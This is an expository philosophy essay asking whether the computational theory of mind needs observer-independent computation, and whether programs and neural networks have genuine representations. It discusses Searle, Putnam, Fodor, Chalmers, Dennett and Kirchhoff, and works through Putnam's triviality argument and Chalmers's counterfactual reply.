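# Does the Computational Theory of Mind Need Computation to Be Observer-Independent, and Do AI Systems Have Genuine Representations?

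## What computation, representation and observer-independence mean

The computational theory of mind is a family of views on which having a mind, or a mental capacity such as reasoning or vision, consists in computing or is explained by it. The philosopher John Searle objected that a physical thing computes only relative to someone who interprets it as computing. If he is right, computing cannot give a brain its mind, because the brain would compute only if a mind already interpreted it that way. People also say that programs and neural networks represent faces, cities or chess positions, but it is similarly unclear whether the states inside these systems are about such things or whether we merely interpret them that way. Both issues arise even for a pocket calculator, which may compute and represent numbers only because we interpret it as doing so.

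When someone presses 3, +, 4 and = on a calculator, the display shows 7. If 4 volts counts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0, four wires inside the calculator at 7, 4, 4 and 4 volts represent 0111, which is seven in binary. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) takes this assignment from the philosopher Ned Block. The voltages don't depend on what anyone thinks, but nothing in the electronics makes 4 volts a 1, and Block himself describes the assignment as conventional. If we swap the labels, the same four wires represent 1000, which is eight. The inputs also change, from three (0011) to twelve (1100) and from four (0100) to eleven (1011). The output is now the sum of the inputs plus one, with sixteen subtracted when the total exceeds fifteen, the largest number four wires can represent. The same rule holds for every other pair of inputs, so under the swapped labels the circuit computes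 a regular function other than addition.

We can ask whether it is a fact about the calculator itself that it adds, and that a certain pattern of voltages in it means seven. The numerals on the keys and display may not settle this, because the manufacturer put them there for us. In a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2017), Searle says that the transitions between electronic states are observer-independent but the computation is observer-relative. He contrasts the machine with a person who does sums, the original meaning of "computer". The person consciously follows the rules of arithmetic, and so computes in a sense that does not depend on an observer. To judge Searle's argument, which a later section discusses, we need to know what the computational theory of mind claims and what is meant by "observer-relative", a term that is less clear than it looks.

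### The main forms of the theory

The idea that thinking is a kind of calculation is much older than the computer. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes identified reasoning with addition and subtraction, but he had no exact account of computing. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, a finite table gives the operation to perform and the state to enter next. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, credit the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts with first linking such machines explicitly to the study of the mind, in 1943. McCulloch and Pitts labelled a neuron's firing 1 and its silence 0, as was done with the wires in the calculator example, and showed that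 circuits of suitably idealised neurons can perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT.

Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in a version called machine functionalism. A turnstile illustrates the idea. If it is locked, a coin unlocks it; if it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. Being "unlocked" is just being in whatever condition has those causes and effects, whether the bolt is steel or plastic. Putnam proposed that a creature with a mind implements a vastly larger table of such rules, with probabilities in place of fixed transitions, and that being in pain is being in one of the states in that table. On this view, silicon creatures could also be in pain if they had the right organisation.

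Block and Jerry Fodor soon found problems with this. A table has finitely many states, but a person seems able to have an unlimited number of different thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and if each thought is one unstructured state, it is hard to see why the two abilities should go together. From 1975 on, Fodor shifted attention from the machine's states to the symbols it manipulates. He supposed that the mind contains a language of thought, whose words JOHN, LOVES and MARY combine into the sentence JOHN LOVES MARY and recombine into MARY LOVES JOHN. On this view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to such a sentence. Thinking is computing over these sentences by rules that depend only on their form, much as a logician can infer "P" from "P and Q" whatever P is about. Well-chosen rules still lead from truths to truths.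 Fodor's version was attractive mainly because it thereby offered to explain how a mechanism could be rational.

The connectionists of the 1980s modelled the mind as a network of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Knowledge in these networks lies in the strengths of the connections, which change with learning. Many connectionists doubted that the brain contains anything like Fodor's sentences, while others thought the brain might use networks to carry out symbolic computation. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the theory as a cluster of positions that agree that the mind is somehow computational but disagree about nearly everything else, including which computations matter and how they relate to physical descriptions. An objection to one of these positions may therefore not apply to another.

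Two kinds of artificial system correspond roughly to Fodor's version and the connectionists' version. A symbolic program stores explicit expressions and applies explicit rules to them. An early one, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For example, a program's memory might hold the expression PARENT(ANN, BOB), along with a rule that adds CHILD(y, x) whenever PARENT(x, y) is in memory. The program would then add CHILD(BOB, ANN). The programmer chose those words because they are English. If the programmer had written G17(K4, K9) instead and changed the rule to match, the machine would have gone through corresponding steps, but a stranger looking at the memory would not have known that it was about a family.

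A neural network consists of nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node has a numerical activation. To get the activation of a node beyond the input layer, one multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. If two inputs have activations 1.0 and 0.5 and their connections have weights 0.8 and −0.4, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero then gives the node an activation of 0.6. The state of a whole layer is a list of such numbers, say (0.6, 0, 1.3), which engineers call an activation vector. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Ordinarily nobody decides what the 0.6 stands for, so what it stands for, if anything, has to be discovered.

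The contrast between neural networks and digital computers is limited, because a single machine can fit both descriptions at different levels. Neural networks usually run on digital computers, and a digital computer is itself a network of logic gates.

### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers usually explain representation in terms of correctness. The belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is true if he is French and false if he isn't. If you seem to see a red sphere, your visual experience is accurate only if a red sphere is there. A state's *content* is what it is about, which determines what would make it accurate or inaccurate. The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, such as a voltage, a pattern of neural firing, an activation vector or a line of ink.

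Vehicle and content can vary independently. The figure 7, the Roman numeral VII and the four voltages in the calculator are different vehicles that, as we read them, share a content. The same pattern of voltages can also be read as seven or as eight. A theory about vehicles need not be a theory about content, or vice versa. Some philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and some hold that the physical basis of a thought can extend beyond the skin, for instance into a notebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* treats these views as logically independent, and quite a few people accept one and reject the other.

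Content is *derived* if it depends on how people use or interpret the thing that has it. The ink marks in a shopping list, for example, are about milk only because people use and read such marks in a certain way. *Original* content, which Searle calls "intrinsic", does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle thinks human thoughts have it, since a shopper's thought can be about milk without anyone reading the shopper's brain. This definition leaves open whether any state has original content. Daniel Dennett holds that we describe people as having beliefs and desires because this predicts what they will do, and he questions whether their states have content beyond that.

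Calling content "original" or "intrinsic" does not imply that it depends only on what goes on inside the thinker, though both words, especially "intrinsic", can suggest this. In a thought experiment of Putnam's, a distant planet is exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. Tyler Burge argued that a person on Earth and a duplicate on that planet, identical except for the water in their bodies, would think thoughts with different contents, one about water and the other about the local liquid. If Burge is right, the contents depend on something outside the two thinkers' heads. But the difference between them doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so both contents may be original.

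### What "observer-relative" can mean

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, suggests testing whether a fact is observer-independent by asking whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon passes this test, and money fails it. Searle grants that the test is only rough, because consciousness would fail it even though he counts consciousness as observer-independent. The problem is larger than he allows, because "relative to an observer" can mean at least four things, and his objection depends on just one of them.

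The names we give to states are arbitrary. An engineer can label 4 volts as 1 or as 0, just as we can give the distance to a wall as 5 metres or as about 16.4 feet. The choice of unit doesn't change the distance. If the calculator's computing were observer-relative only in this way, every measurable quantity would be too, and that would not be a problem for the computational theory of mind.

Our *explanatory interests* also determine what we group together. Searle points out, for a different purpose, that a bonfire and a rusty shovel are both cases of oxidation, although they look nothing alike. A chemist would group them together and a firefighter would not, each for good reasons, but the iron combines with oxygen however we classify it. Similarly, someone studying a calculator may care about its heat or its arithmetic. Their interests select which facts about the calculator they study,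 but this doesn't by itself show that interests create any of those facts.

Money depends on observers in a far stronger way, because it exists only through people's *use* of it. A twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars because people treat it as money, not because of its physics and chemistry. Searle also gives the example of chairs. A rock shaped like a chair functions as one only if somebody sits on it or regards it as a seat. This is the sense of "observer-relative" that matters for his objection, and the sense used from here on. It does not mean "a matter of opinion". As Searle insists, anyone who believes the bill is worth fifty dollars is wrong. So if calculators compute only in the sense in which bills are money, it is still true that they compute, but their computing depends on people's use of them and so could not exist first and bring a mind into being.

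Lastly, a property may depend on *relations to things outside* the object that has it. A dent in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it. Wind and water could produce a dent of exactly the same shape, and it would not be a footprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* makes the same point with mosquito bites, since a surgeon could make an indistinguishable mark on the skin that would not be a bite. Yet dinosaurs left footprints long before anybody could recognise them, so no one's attitude makes a dent a footprint. (Searle's rough test gives an unclear answer here, because footprints need animals, and perhaps conscious ones. But the animal makes the footprint by stepping, not by thinking of the dent as a footprint.) Showing that a property is missing from the physics of the object itself therefore does not show that an observer put it there.

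The heart is a harder and more important case, because several accounts of computation and of content rely on functions. Burge observes that whether something counts as a heart depends, roughly, on whether its biological function in its normal environment is to pump blood, which is again a relational matter. Searle agrees that hearts pump blood whatever we think, and in 1990 he used this as his model of an intrinsic fact. But in *Social Ontology* he holds that pumping is the heart's *function* only because we value life and survival. If we thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God with a thumping noise, he argues, the heart's function would be to thump. His reason is that "function", unlike "cause", implies a norm, a way the thing is supposed to work. He notes that many people disagree with him.

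A common reply appeals to natural selection. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood, and the thumping was a by-product. This difference between pumping and thumping is a fact about the history of the species, and it would remain even if everyone valued thumping over pumping. Searle can still deny that this history amounts to a norm, and whether it does is a fair question, but he cannot say that the history depends on our attitudes. So the heart, like the footprint, has a relational property that no observer confers, though it remains disputed whether that property counts as a function.

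### Two questions

The calculator puzzle raises two questions. The first, about computation, is whether a physical system computes, and computes one function rather than another, regardless of what anyone thinks or says about it. The second, about content, is whether any state of the system is about something without getting its content from the people who built or use the system.

An answer to one question does not settle the other. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini contend that a machine could compute with symbols that have no meaning. If so, the calculator might really add, or at least really carry out some computation, even though nothing in it means seven. Conversely, the metal strip in an old thermostat bends reliably with the temperature. On a generous theory of content, the bend might represent the temperature, but we would not ordinarily say that the strip computes. Some philosophers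 do tie the questions together. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and on what Colombo calls semantic accounts, only a system that manipulates representations can compute. On such a view, it matters what kind of content computation requires. If the calculator must have content in order to compute, and all its content comes from us, then whether it computes depends on us too.

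## Which versions of the theory need observer-independent computation

Most versions of the theory need observer-independent computation. If a mental state is a computation, or some computation is enough for a mind, or computations explain what minds can do, then at least some computation has to occur whether or not anyone interprets it. A defender of the theory can avoid this commitment by treating computation purely as a useful model of the mind, or by denying that having a mind is itself independent of observers, but both options have drawbacks.

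### The commitment argument

Suppose a castaway, alone on an island that nobody else knows about, has a toothache. The following argument applies to her pain.

1. Being in pain consists in performing certain computations.
2. Whether a creature is in pain does not depend on whether anyone interprets it.
3. So whether the creature performs those computations does not depend on whether anyone interprets it.

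The conclusion follows because, if the pain just is the computing, both must depend on the same things. If the computing needed an interpreter, the castaway's tooth would not hurt until somebody found her. The same reasoning applies to any mental state for which the two premises hold.

The conclusion covers only the computations that make up mental states, so a person who accepts it can still think that a pocket calculator adds only because of how we use it. They can also label a neuron's firing either 1 or 0, as long as the castaway's pain does not depend on the choice.

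The argument also leaves open whether the theory is true. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that if computing were just a matter of freely chosen interpretation, a computational theory would make consciousness observer-relative. They conclude that such a theory has to rest on more than interpretation. Spencer and colleagues, as reported in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), hold that a physical system computes only under an observer's interpretation, and infer that computation cannot ground consciousness. Both sides therefore agree that the theory needs observer-independent computation, but disagree about whether that idea can be defended.

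A second argument counts against the objection that the castaway observes herself and perhaps interprets her own brain.

### The regress of interpreters

Interpreting something is a mental act. If every mental act consists in computing, and all computing needs interpretation, then the castaway's interpretation of her brain needs another interpretation, which needs another in turn. Either the series goes on forever, or it stops at an interpretation that does not consist in computing. If it stops, the theory is false of at least one mental act, the one that all the others depend on.

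The series could also form a loop, with two castaways who each interpret the other. This is not obviously contradictory, but if each castaway's mind consisted in being interpreted by the other, the loop could not explain how either came to have a mind, because each would need the other to have one already. Money also involves a loop, since I accept a bill because I expect you to accept it, and you accept it because you expect me to, but people with expectations existed before money did. This regress argument requires only that computing is supposed to explain minds, not that minds are independent of observers.

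Searle's version of the regress is the "homunculus fallacy", the mistake of treating the brain as if a little man inside were using it to compute. His main example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system turns a two-dimensional array on the retina into a description of the three-dimensional scene. Searle asks who reads the description. The customer who buys a computer can read its output, but a brain has no such outside user.

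Many cognitive scientists follow Dennett in answering that we can "discharge" the homunculus by replacing him with a team of stupider ones. Searle illustrates this with a computer that multiplies six by eight. The top homunculus can multiply. We can replace him with one who can't multiply but can add six to itself seven times, and then with others who can only convert decimal numbers to binary and operate on binary symbols. The homunculi at the bottom can only print a zero or erase a one. A simple switch can do that, so on this view we no longer need any homunculi.

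This answers a different worry from Searle's. Explaining seeing by an inner viewer who sees just as well as we do would explain nothing, and breaking the viewer down into stupider parts fixes that. But Searle is asking what makes anything in the machine a zero or a one. The switch at the bottom alternates between two voltages, and Searle is right that making the parts simpler does not, by itself, explain why one of those voltages counts as a zero. The reply also needs an account of what it is for a physical part to perform a simple computational step with nobody reading it. With that account, decomposition becomes useful again, because if the switches perform their steps without a reader, a suitable arrangement of switches may not need one either.

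Searle also says his opponents readily concede that multiplication is observer-relative, and argues that they must then concede the same about the zeros and ones. This argument is weaker, because they need not make the first concession, and even if they do, the second doesn't follow. People created the constellation Orion, for example, by grouping stars that exist independently of observers.

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner 2026) gives the most recent version of the regress. It argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. However complicated the map becomes, it cannot produce the agent needed to draw it. Lerchner denies that this puts a homunculus back in the brain, since the mapmaker is the whole living organism. This position is consistent, and it takes one of the ways out just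 described by stopping the regress at a mind that doesn't consist in computing. But it gives a defender of the theory no reason to give up unless computing does require a mapmaker, which the defender will deny.

### Why sufficiency is enough

A more cautious theorist might hold only that there is some computation such that anything that carries it out has a mind. Chalmers (2012) defends this as the thesis of computational sufficiency in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. The thesis allows that other things might have minds without computing. It may therefore seem to escape the commitment argument, because if computing is only one way to produce pain, computation and pain could depend on different things.

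The theory faces a problem if some computation is enough for pain and what a machine computes depends on an observer. Suppose Alice interprets a machine's changing voltages as the steps of that computation, without touching the machine. If her interpretation makes it true that the machine performs the computation, then the machine is now in pain. But Alice can't put a machine in pain just by interpreting it. So the machine must have been in pain before she arrived, and anything else that someone could interpret in the same way must be in pain too, even if nobody ever does so.

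So whatever makes it possible to interpret the machine as performing the computation is already enough for pain, whether or not Alice interprets it that way. A sufficiency theorist has to say what this observer-independent condition is. The condition needs to be demanding, because if people could interpret nearly anything as performing the computation, nearly everything would be in pain.

Chalmers proposes to ground computation in causal organisation, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another. On his account, a system carries out a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He also argues that the right organisation is enough for experience, using a thought experiment. Surgeons install a silicon circuit next to a circuit in your brain with exactly the same inputs and outputs, and add a switch that puts one or the other in charge. If experience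 depended on the material, flipping the switch might change your experience of red into one of blue, yet you would behave just as before and have no way of noticing the change. Chalmers finds this absurd, and concludes that experience depends on the causal pattern and not on the material. Digestion does depend on the material, since metal parts with the same causal pattern as a stomach would not break down any food.

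Lerchner objects that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out the metabolism that Lerchner thinks experience depends on. This is a serious objection to the sufficiency thesis, since Chalmers's argument rests partly on intuitions about what one would notice. But the objection concerns which physical facts matter for experience. No step of Chalmers's argument relies on anyone's interpretation of the brain, so his thesis at least has the right form to meet the commitment.

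### Causal organisation and content

Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of his conditions for computing. He points out that a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules may have no interesting interpretation, but we should still be able to say what it would take to build one. His account therefore requires objective causal organisation, but does not require the computing states to be about anything.

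Anyone who accepts Fodor's account of belief, and thinks that people have their beliefs regardless of interpretation, must also hold that sentences in the language of thought have original content. In an example from Colombo and Piccinini, a desire to eat pizza and a belief that the pizzeria serves it cause someone to go there. On Fodor's account, the belief is about pizza because a sentence in the language of thought is about pizza. If that sentence were about pizza only because somebody read it that way, then whether the person had the belief would depend on the reader.

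If computing is observer-independent but no computational state has original content, then Fodor's version of the theory is false. Chalmers could still hold that some computation is enough for pain. He would have more difficulty with beliefs, because they have to be about something, but he already allows that computation may not settle everything about them. Knowledge, for instance, depends partly on the world, because a person can't know that it is raining if it isn't. He says computation supplies only what the brain contributes to such states. If the rest of a belief's content has to come from somewhere else, it need not come from an interpreter.

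Ma and Kanai try to specify what the weaker commitment requires for consciousness. The relevant property must hold without an observer's labels and stay the same when the labels change, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we rotate the axes on which we plot it. Which side of a coin counts as "heads" in a bet fails this test because nothing in the coin settles it. The property must also lie in how the system's states constrain one another, which intervening on those states can reveal. Ma and Kanai offer these conditions as the minimum that any computational theory of consciousness must meet, not as enough for consciousness.

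They also concede that readers who reserve the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets may regard this as a different theory. Searle grants that we could no doubt discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a run of vi, a text-editing program, but he denies that such a pattern amounts to computing unless an agent interprets it. He also denies that the pattern explains anything about how the brain works, so the theorist can't settle the dispute just by giving up the word "computation" and talking about causal organisation instead.

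### Computation as an explanation

Many cognitive scientists claim only that computing explains particular mental capacities. Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* describes one example, Marr's explanation of how we detect edges. Marr proposed that the early visual system smooths out noise in the image and calculates how quickly the light intensity changes from point to point. One can accept this explanation without thinking that seeing an edge consists in such a calculation, or that a machine doing it would see.

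Explanations can appeal to observer-relative facts. The value of a twenty-dollar bill helps explain why a shopkeeper hands over the groceries, but it does so through the shopkeeper's belief that the bill is valuable. Searle accepts explanations of this kind for commercial computers. He thinks we can say that a machine responds to a key as it does because it is running the text editor vi, but that we are then partly citing the intentions of its programmers.

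Marr's explanation of vision does not depend on anyone interpreting the visual system. Animals detected edges long before anyone had a theory of vision. If their visual systems computed only because scientists would one day interpret them that way, the computing could not have helped the animals see. So the explanatory version of the theory is also committed to observer-independent computation, though only for the particular computations it cites. Piccinini openly accepts this and ties computing to mechanisms' functions, which he takes to be objective.

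Searle replies that we could also ask how a nail computes the distance it will travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. The description may be useful, but nobody would say that the nail is carrying out a hammering algorithm, and Searle thinks that visual systems compute no more than nails do. The example shows that a description can fit a system and be useful without revealing how the system works. This does not prove Searle right about vision, but it means that a defender of Marr has to say what the visual system has that the nail lacks.

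### Computation as a useful model

One can also stop claiming that the brain computes. Michael Kirchhoff, introducing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), compares computation in cognitive science to the ideal gas in physics. Physicists treat the molecules of an ideal gas as if they had no size. No such gas exists, but physicists can learn a good deal about real gases from the model. Kirchhoff thinks cognitive scientists use the ideas of computation and representation in the same way when they model the mind, and that the brain does not literally compute.

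This version does not need observer-independent computation, because it does not attribute computation to the brain. It is also no longer a theory of what minds are. Colombo and Piccinini point out that it leaves the success of computational models unexplained. Someone who thinks the brain computes can say that the models work because they are true, or nearly so, but someone who agrees with Kirchhoff needs another explanation.

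The philosopher Corey Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, replies that scientists use computational models in two different ways. Astrophysicists simulate black holes on computers without thinking that black holes compute. Neuroscientists simulate brains, and many of them think that brains really do compute. A computer model can also describe a non-computational process inside something that computes, as when engineers model the flow of heat through a laptop. So even if many models of the brain are merely models, the brain may still compute.

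Maley's larger worry is that if idealisation shows that brains do not compute, as Kirchhoff argues, it also seems to show that no physical system computes. Egan makes the same complaint. For example, the total current in a parallel circuit is the sum of the currents in its branches. The equation is an idealisation, but it would be odd to conclude that the currents in the real circuit do not add up.

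Kirchhoff denies this consequence in his *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*. He notes that the function in Marr's theory of edge detection involves a curve that extends to infinity, exact derivatives and infinitely precise numbers. A laptop cannot compute that function exactly but can approximate it to any finite precision. He therefore accepts that machines compute but insists that we have no evidence that nervous systems do.

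If this reply is right and a laptop computes by coming close enough to a mathematical function, then a brain could too, and the idealisation of brain models no longer separates brains from laptops. Kirchhoff needs another difference. One obvious candidate is that engineers decided which of the laptop's physical states correspond to which computational states, and built it accordingly. But if the laptop computes *because* of their decision, Kirchhoff's position is close to Searle's. If it doesn't, he needs a criterion that laptops meet and brains have not been shown to meet. Those who think that the brain does compute need a criterion as well. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes that view seriously but warns that without empirical criteria computation "remains a matter of perspective", especially in systems that nobody designed to compute.

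### Dennett and real patterns

The remaining option is to deny that having a mental state is independent of observers. Dennett comes closest to doing this. He holds that we predict one another by taking the *intentional stance*, in which we treat someone as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. For Dennett, a creature has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does.

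This can sound as if beliefs existed only in the mind of the person making the predictions, and Dennett once called his view "instrumentalism". But Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard the label as a tactical error and described himself as a sort of realist. Dennett (1991) explains this realism in *Real Patterns* using a picture of 900 black and white dots. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it consists mostly of black and white bars, we can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits unless there are a great many exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows some description of the picture that is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Giving the picture a short name doesn't count, because a system that could name every possible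 picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

His main example is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a universal Turing machine, so one could in principle program it to play chess. To predict its next move from the rule for cells, we would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict the move with far less calculation by looking for a good one, though the prediction might occasionally be wrong, since the program may play badly.

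On this account, beliefs are not observer-relative in the way money is. The shortcut is available because of how the cells behave, and it would be available even if nobody took it. Dennett does accept a "loose but unbreakable link" between patterns and observers, but only to observers who *could* recognise the pattern. This also avoids the regress. If a creature had beliefs only when somebody actually took the intentional stance towards it, that person would need beliefs too, and so would need somebody else to take the stance towards them.

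In some cases, though, Dennett does leave the matter to the observer. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting their acquaintance Ella. The schemes agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but only Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself. If she does, Jones can dismiss the failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Suppose both schemes predict her well over the long run and neither can be improved by learning from the other's successes. Dennett then thinks that there is no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs, and that the choice between them is "up to the observer".

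Dennett says something similar about computation. Two people may agree about everything a device will do and yet take it to be two different Turing machines, because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. A computational theorist who follows him can accept some indeterminacy in what the brain computes, provided there is matching indeterminacy in what the person believes. But the patterns still have to exist without an interpreter, so his position doesn't support the view that computation exists only when people assign it to a system.

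Fodor, whom Dennett calls an "industrial-strength Realist", would not accept even this much indeterminacy. He thinks the pattern we find in people's behaviour is real only if it reflects a matching pattern of structures in their brains, namely sentences in the language of thought. Dennett says Fodor has gone well beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim he is wrong. Dennett's account of belief has some appeal, since it is often hard to say exactly what a person believes.

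This view is much less appealing as an account of pain. *Real Patterns* is about beliefs and desires, and we can perhaps accept that no fact settles which of two schemes correctly describes Ella's, but it is harder to accept that no fact settles whether the castaway's tooth hurts. For pain, at least, the premise that mental states do not depend on observers looks secure, so a computational theory of pain needs computation that does not depend on observers either.

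The table sets out what each version requires.

| Version | Must the computing be observer-independent? | Must the computing involve original content? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental states are computational states (Putnam) | Yes | No |
| Some computation is enough for a mind (Chalmers) | Yes, or at least whatever makes a system readable as computing must be | No, though beliefs must get their content from somewhere |
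| Thinking is computing over inner sentences (Fodor) | Yes | Yes |
| Computing explains mental capacities (Marr, Piccinini) | Yes, for the computations that the explanation cites | Only if the explanation also cites content |
| Beliefs are patterns in behaviour (Dennett) | The patterns must be, but observers may choose between equally good ones | No content beyond what the patterns support |
| Computing is a useful model (Kirchhoff) | No | No |

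## Whether every physical object computes everything

*Triviality arguments* threaten the observer-independent computation that most versions of the theory need. They are meant to show that, on a plausible definition of what it takes for a physical system to implement, or carry out, an abstract computation, nearly every object implements nearly every computation. If that were right, and some computation were enough for pain, the rocks on the castaway's island would be in pain too.

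### The simple mapping account

The warning lamp at a level crossing flashes on and off once a second. It seems to implement an abstract machine with two states, A and B, that always moves from A to B and from B to A, because the lamp's changes match the machine's if we count "on" as A and "off" as B.

The *simple mapping account* turns this thought into a definition. *Computation in Context* (2024) states the account roughly as follows: a physical system implements an abstract machine if there is a mapping f from the system's physical states to the machine's states under which the physical transitions mirror the machine's. That is, whenever the system is in a state p₁ that f maps to m₁, and the machine's rule leads from m₁ to m₂, the system must go into a state p₂ that f maps to m₂.

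```
        machine's rule
   m₁  ---------------->  m₂
   ^                      ^
   | f                    | f
   |                      |
   p₁  ---------------->  p₂
           physics
```

There are two routes from the bottom left of this diagram to the top right. We can let the physics run for one step and then translate the result, or translate first and then apply the rule. The diagram "commutes" if both routes lead to the same place. If T(p) is the physical state that follows p, and R(m) is the machine state that follows m, this means that f(T(p)) = R(f(p)).

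The account uses only the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map, and it works for many kinds of computing machine. But it puts no limits on f, and the triviality arguments depend on this.

### Putnam's theorem

Putnam later turned against his own machine functionalism. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states, and a system is "open" if outside influences such as light and gravity reach it. The proof first deals with automata that have no inputs, whose present state alone determines the next one. Chalmers reconstructs the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

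Putnam makes two physical assumptions. The *Principle of Continuity* is roughly that physical fields vary without jumps. The *Principle of Noncyclical Behavior* is that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. Putnam argues that this holds because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching the system and affecting its state. Chalmers suspects that such signals might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the principle because it would be bad enough if every system that never repeats a total state implemented every automaton.

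Suppose a rock in the sun warms steadily from 20.0 to 20.7 degrees between 12:00 and 12:07. For simplicity, let its temperature stand in for its total physical state. Putnam's example is a two-state machine, which has to run through the sequence ABABABA in those seven minutes. We group the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute as s₁, those of the second minute as s₂, and so on. Because the rock never repeats a state, no state falls into two groups.

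| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from | 20.0° | 20.1° | 20.2° | 20.3° | 20.4° | 20.5° | 20.6° |
| Group | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Machine state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We define physical state a as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and physical state b as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. If f maps a to A and b to B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine should.

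The same argument works for any automaton without inputs. Such an automaton has only one possible future from any starting state, so we can match each state in that future, however complicated the sequence, to a successive interval in the rock's life. We then group together all the rock's physical states that are matched to the same automaton state. If implementing some such automaton were enough for pain, the rock would be in pain. Putnam concluded that functionalism cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

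Others have reached similar conclusions less formally. Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in the sun, with so much microscopic activity that it might briefly run the same program as a human being. Searle claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he adds, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs. Unlike Putnam, Searle does not construct the mapping. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably block the result, and he relies more on a different claim, that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one.

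According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of the computational theory of mind generally accept that an unrestricted mapping account would undermine the theory, so they add constraints on what counts as implementing a computation.

Chalmers does not rely on the objection that states like a are unnatural, although "between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, or between 20.2 and 20.3, or..." hardly sounds like a genuine state of a rock. He knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude them, and the line has to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He also rejects the charge that Putnam's states change their meaning over time. We used the clock to pick out the temperatures, but a rock at 20.25 degrees is in state a whatever the time.

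### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that whether a system implements a computation depends on what it would do as well as what it actually does. If the abstract machine's rule leads from state A to state B, the physical system must go into a state corresponding to B whenever it is in a state corresponding to A, however it got there. He calls this requirement a strong conditional.

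Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun thirty seconds after 12:02 and held the rock at 20.25 degrees for the next ten minutes. The rock would have stayed in state a when the machine should have moved on to B. Putnam argues that being in a causes the rock to go into b, because someone with unlimited mathematical ability could work out everything the rock will do from its present state and the conditions at its boundary. But this person would also need to know the boundary conditions during the following minutes, including whether a cloud passes. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

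The rock also fails to reflect the parts of the machine that its run never reaches. Suppose the machine has two more states, C and D, and a rule that takes it from C to D and back. If it starts in A, it never enters either. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify which states of the rock are C and D. We could declare that a rock at 50 degrees is in C, but we would have no reason to think that it would then go into D. Putnam has reproduced only one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace. Ma and Kanai similarly say that an isolated trajectory fits many computations, but real computing mechanisms are organised spaces of possible trajectories.

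Putnam had considered a similar objection and found it too vague, because philosophers often explain claims about what would have happened by comparing how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't need a measure of similarity. They require only that the transition be lawful, as gravity is. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some accident of the environment, that would not be a law.

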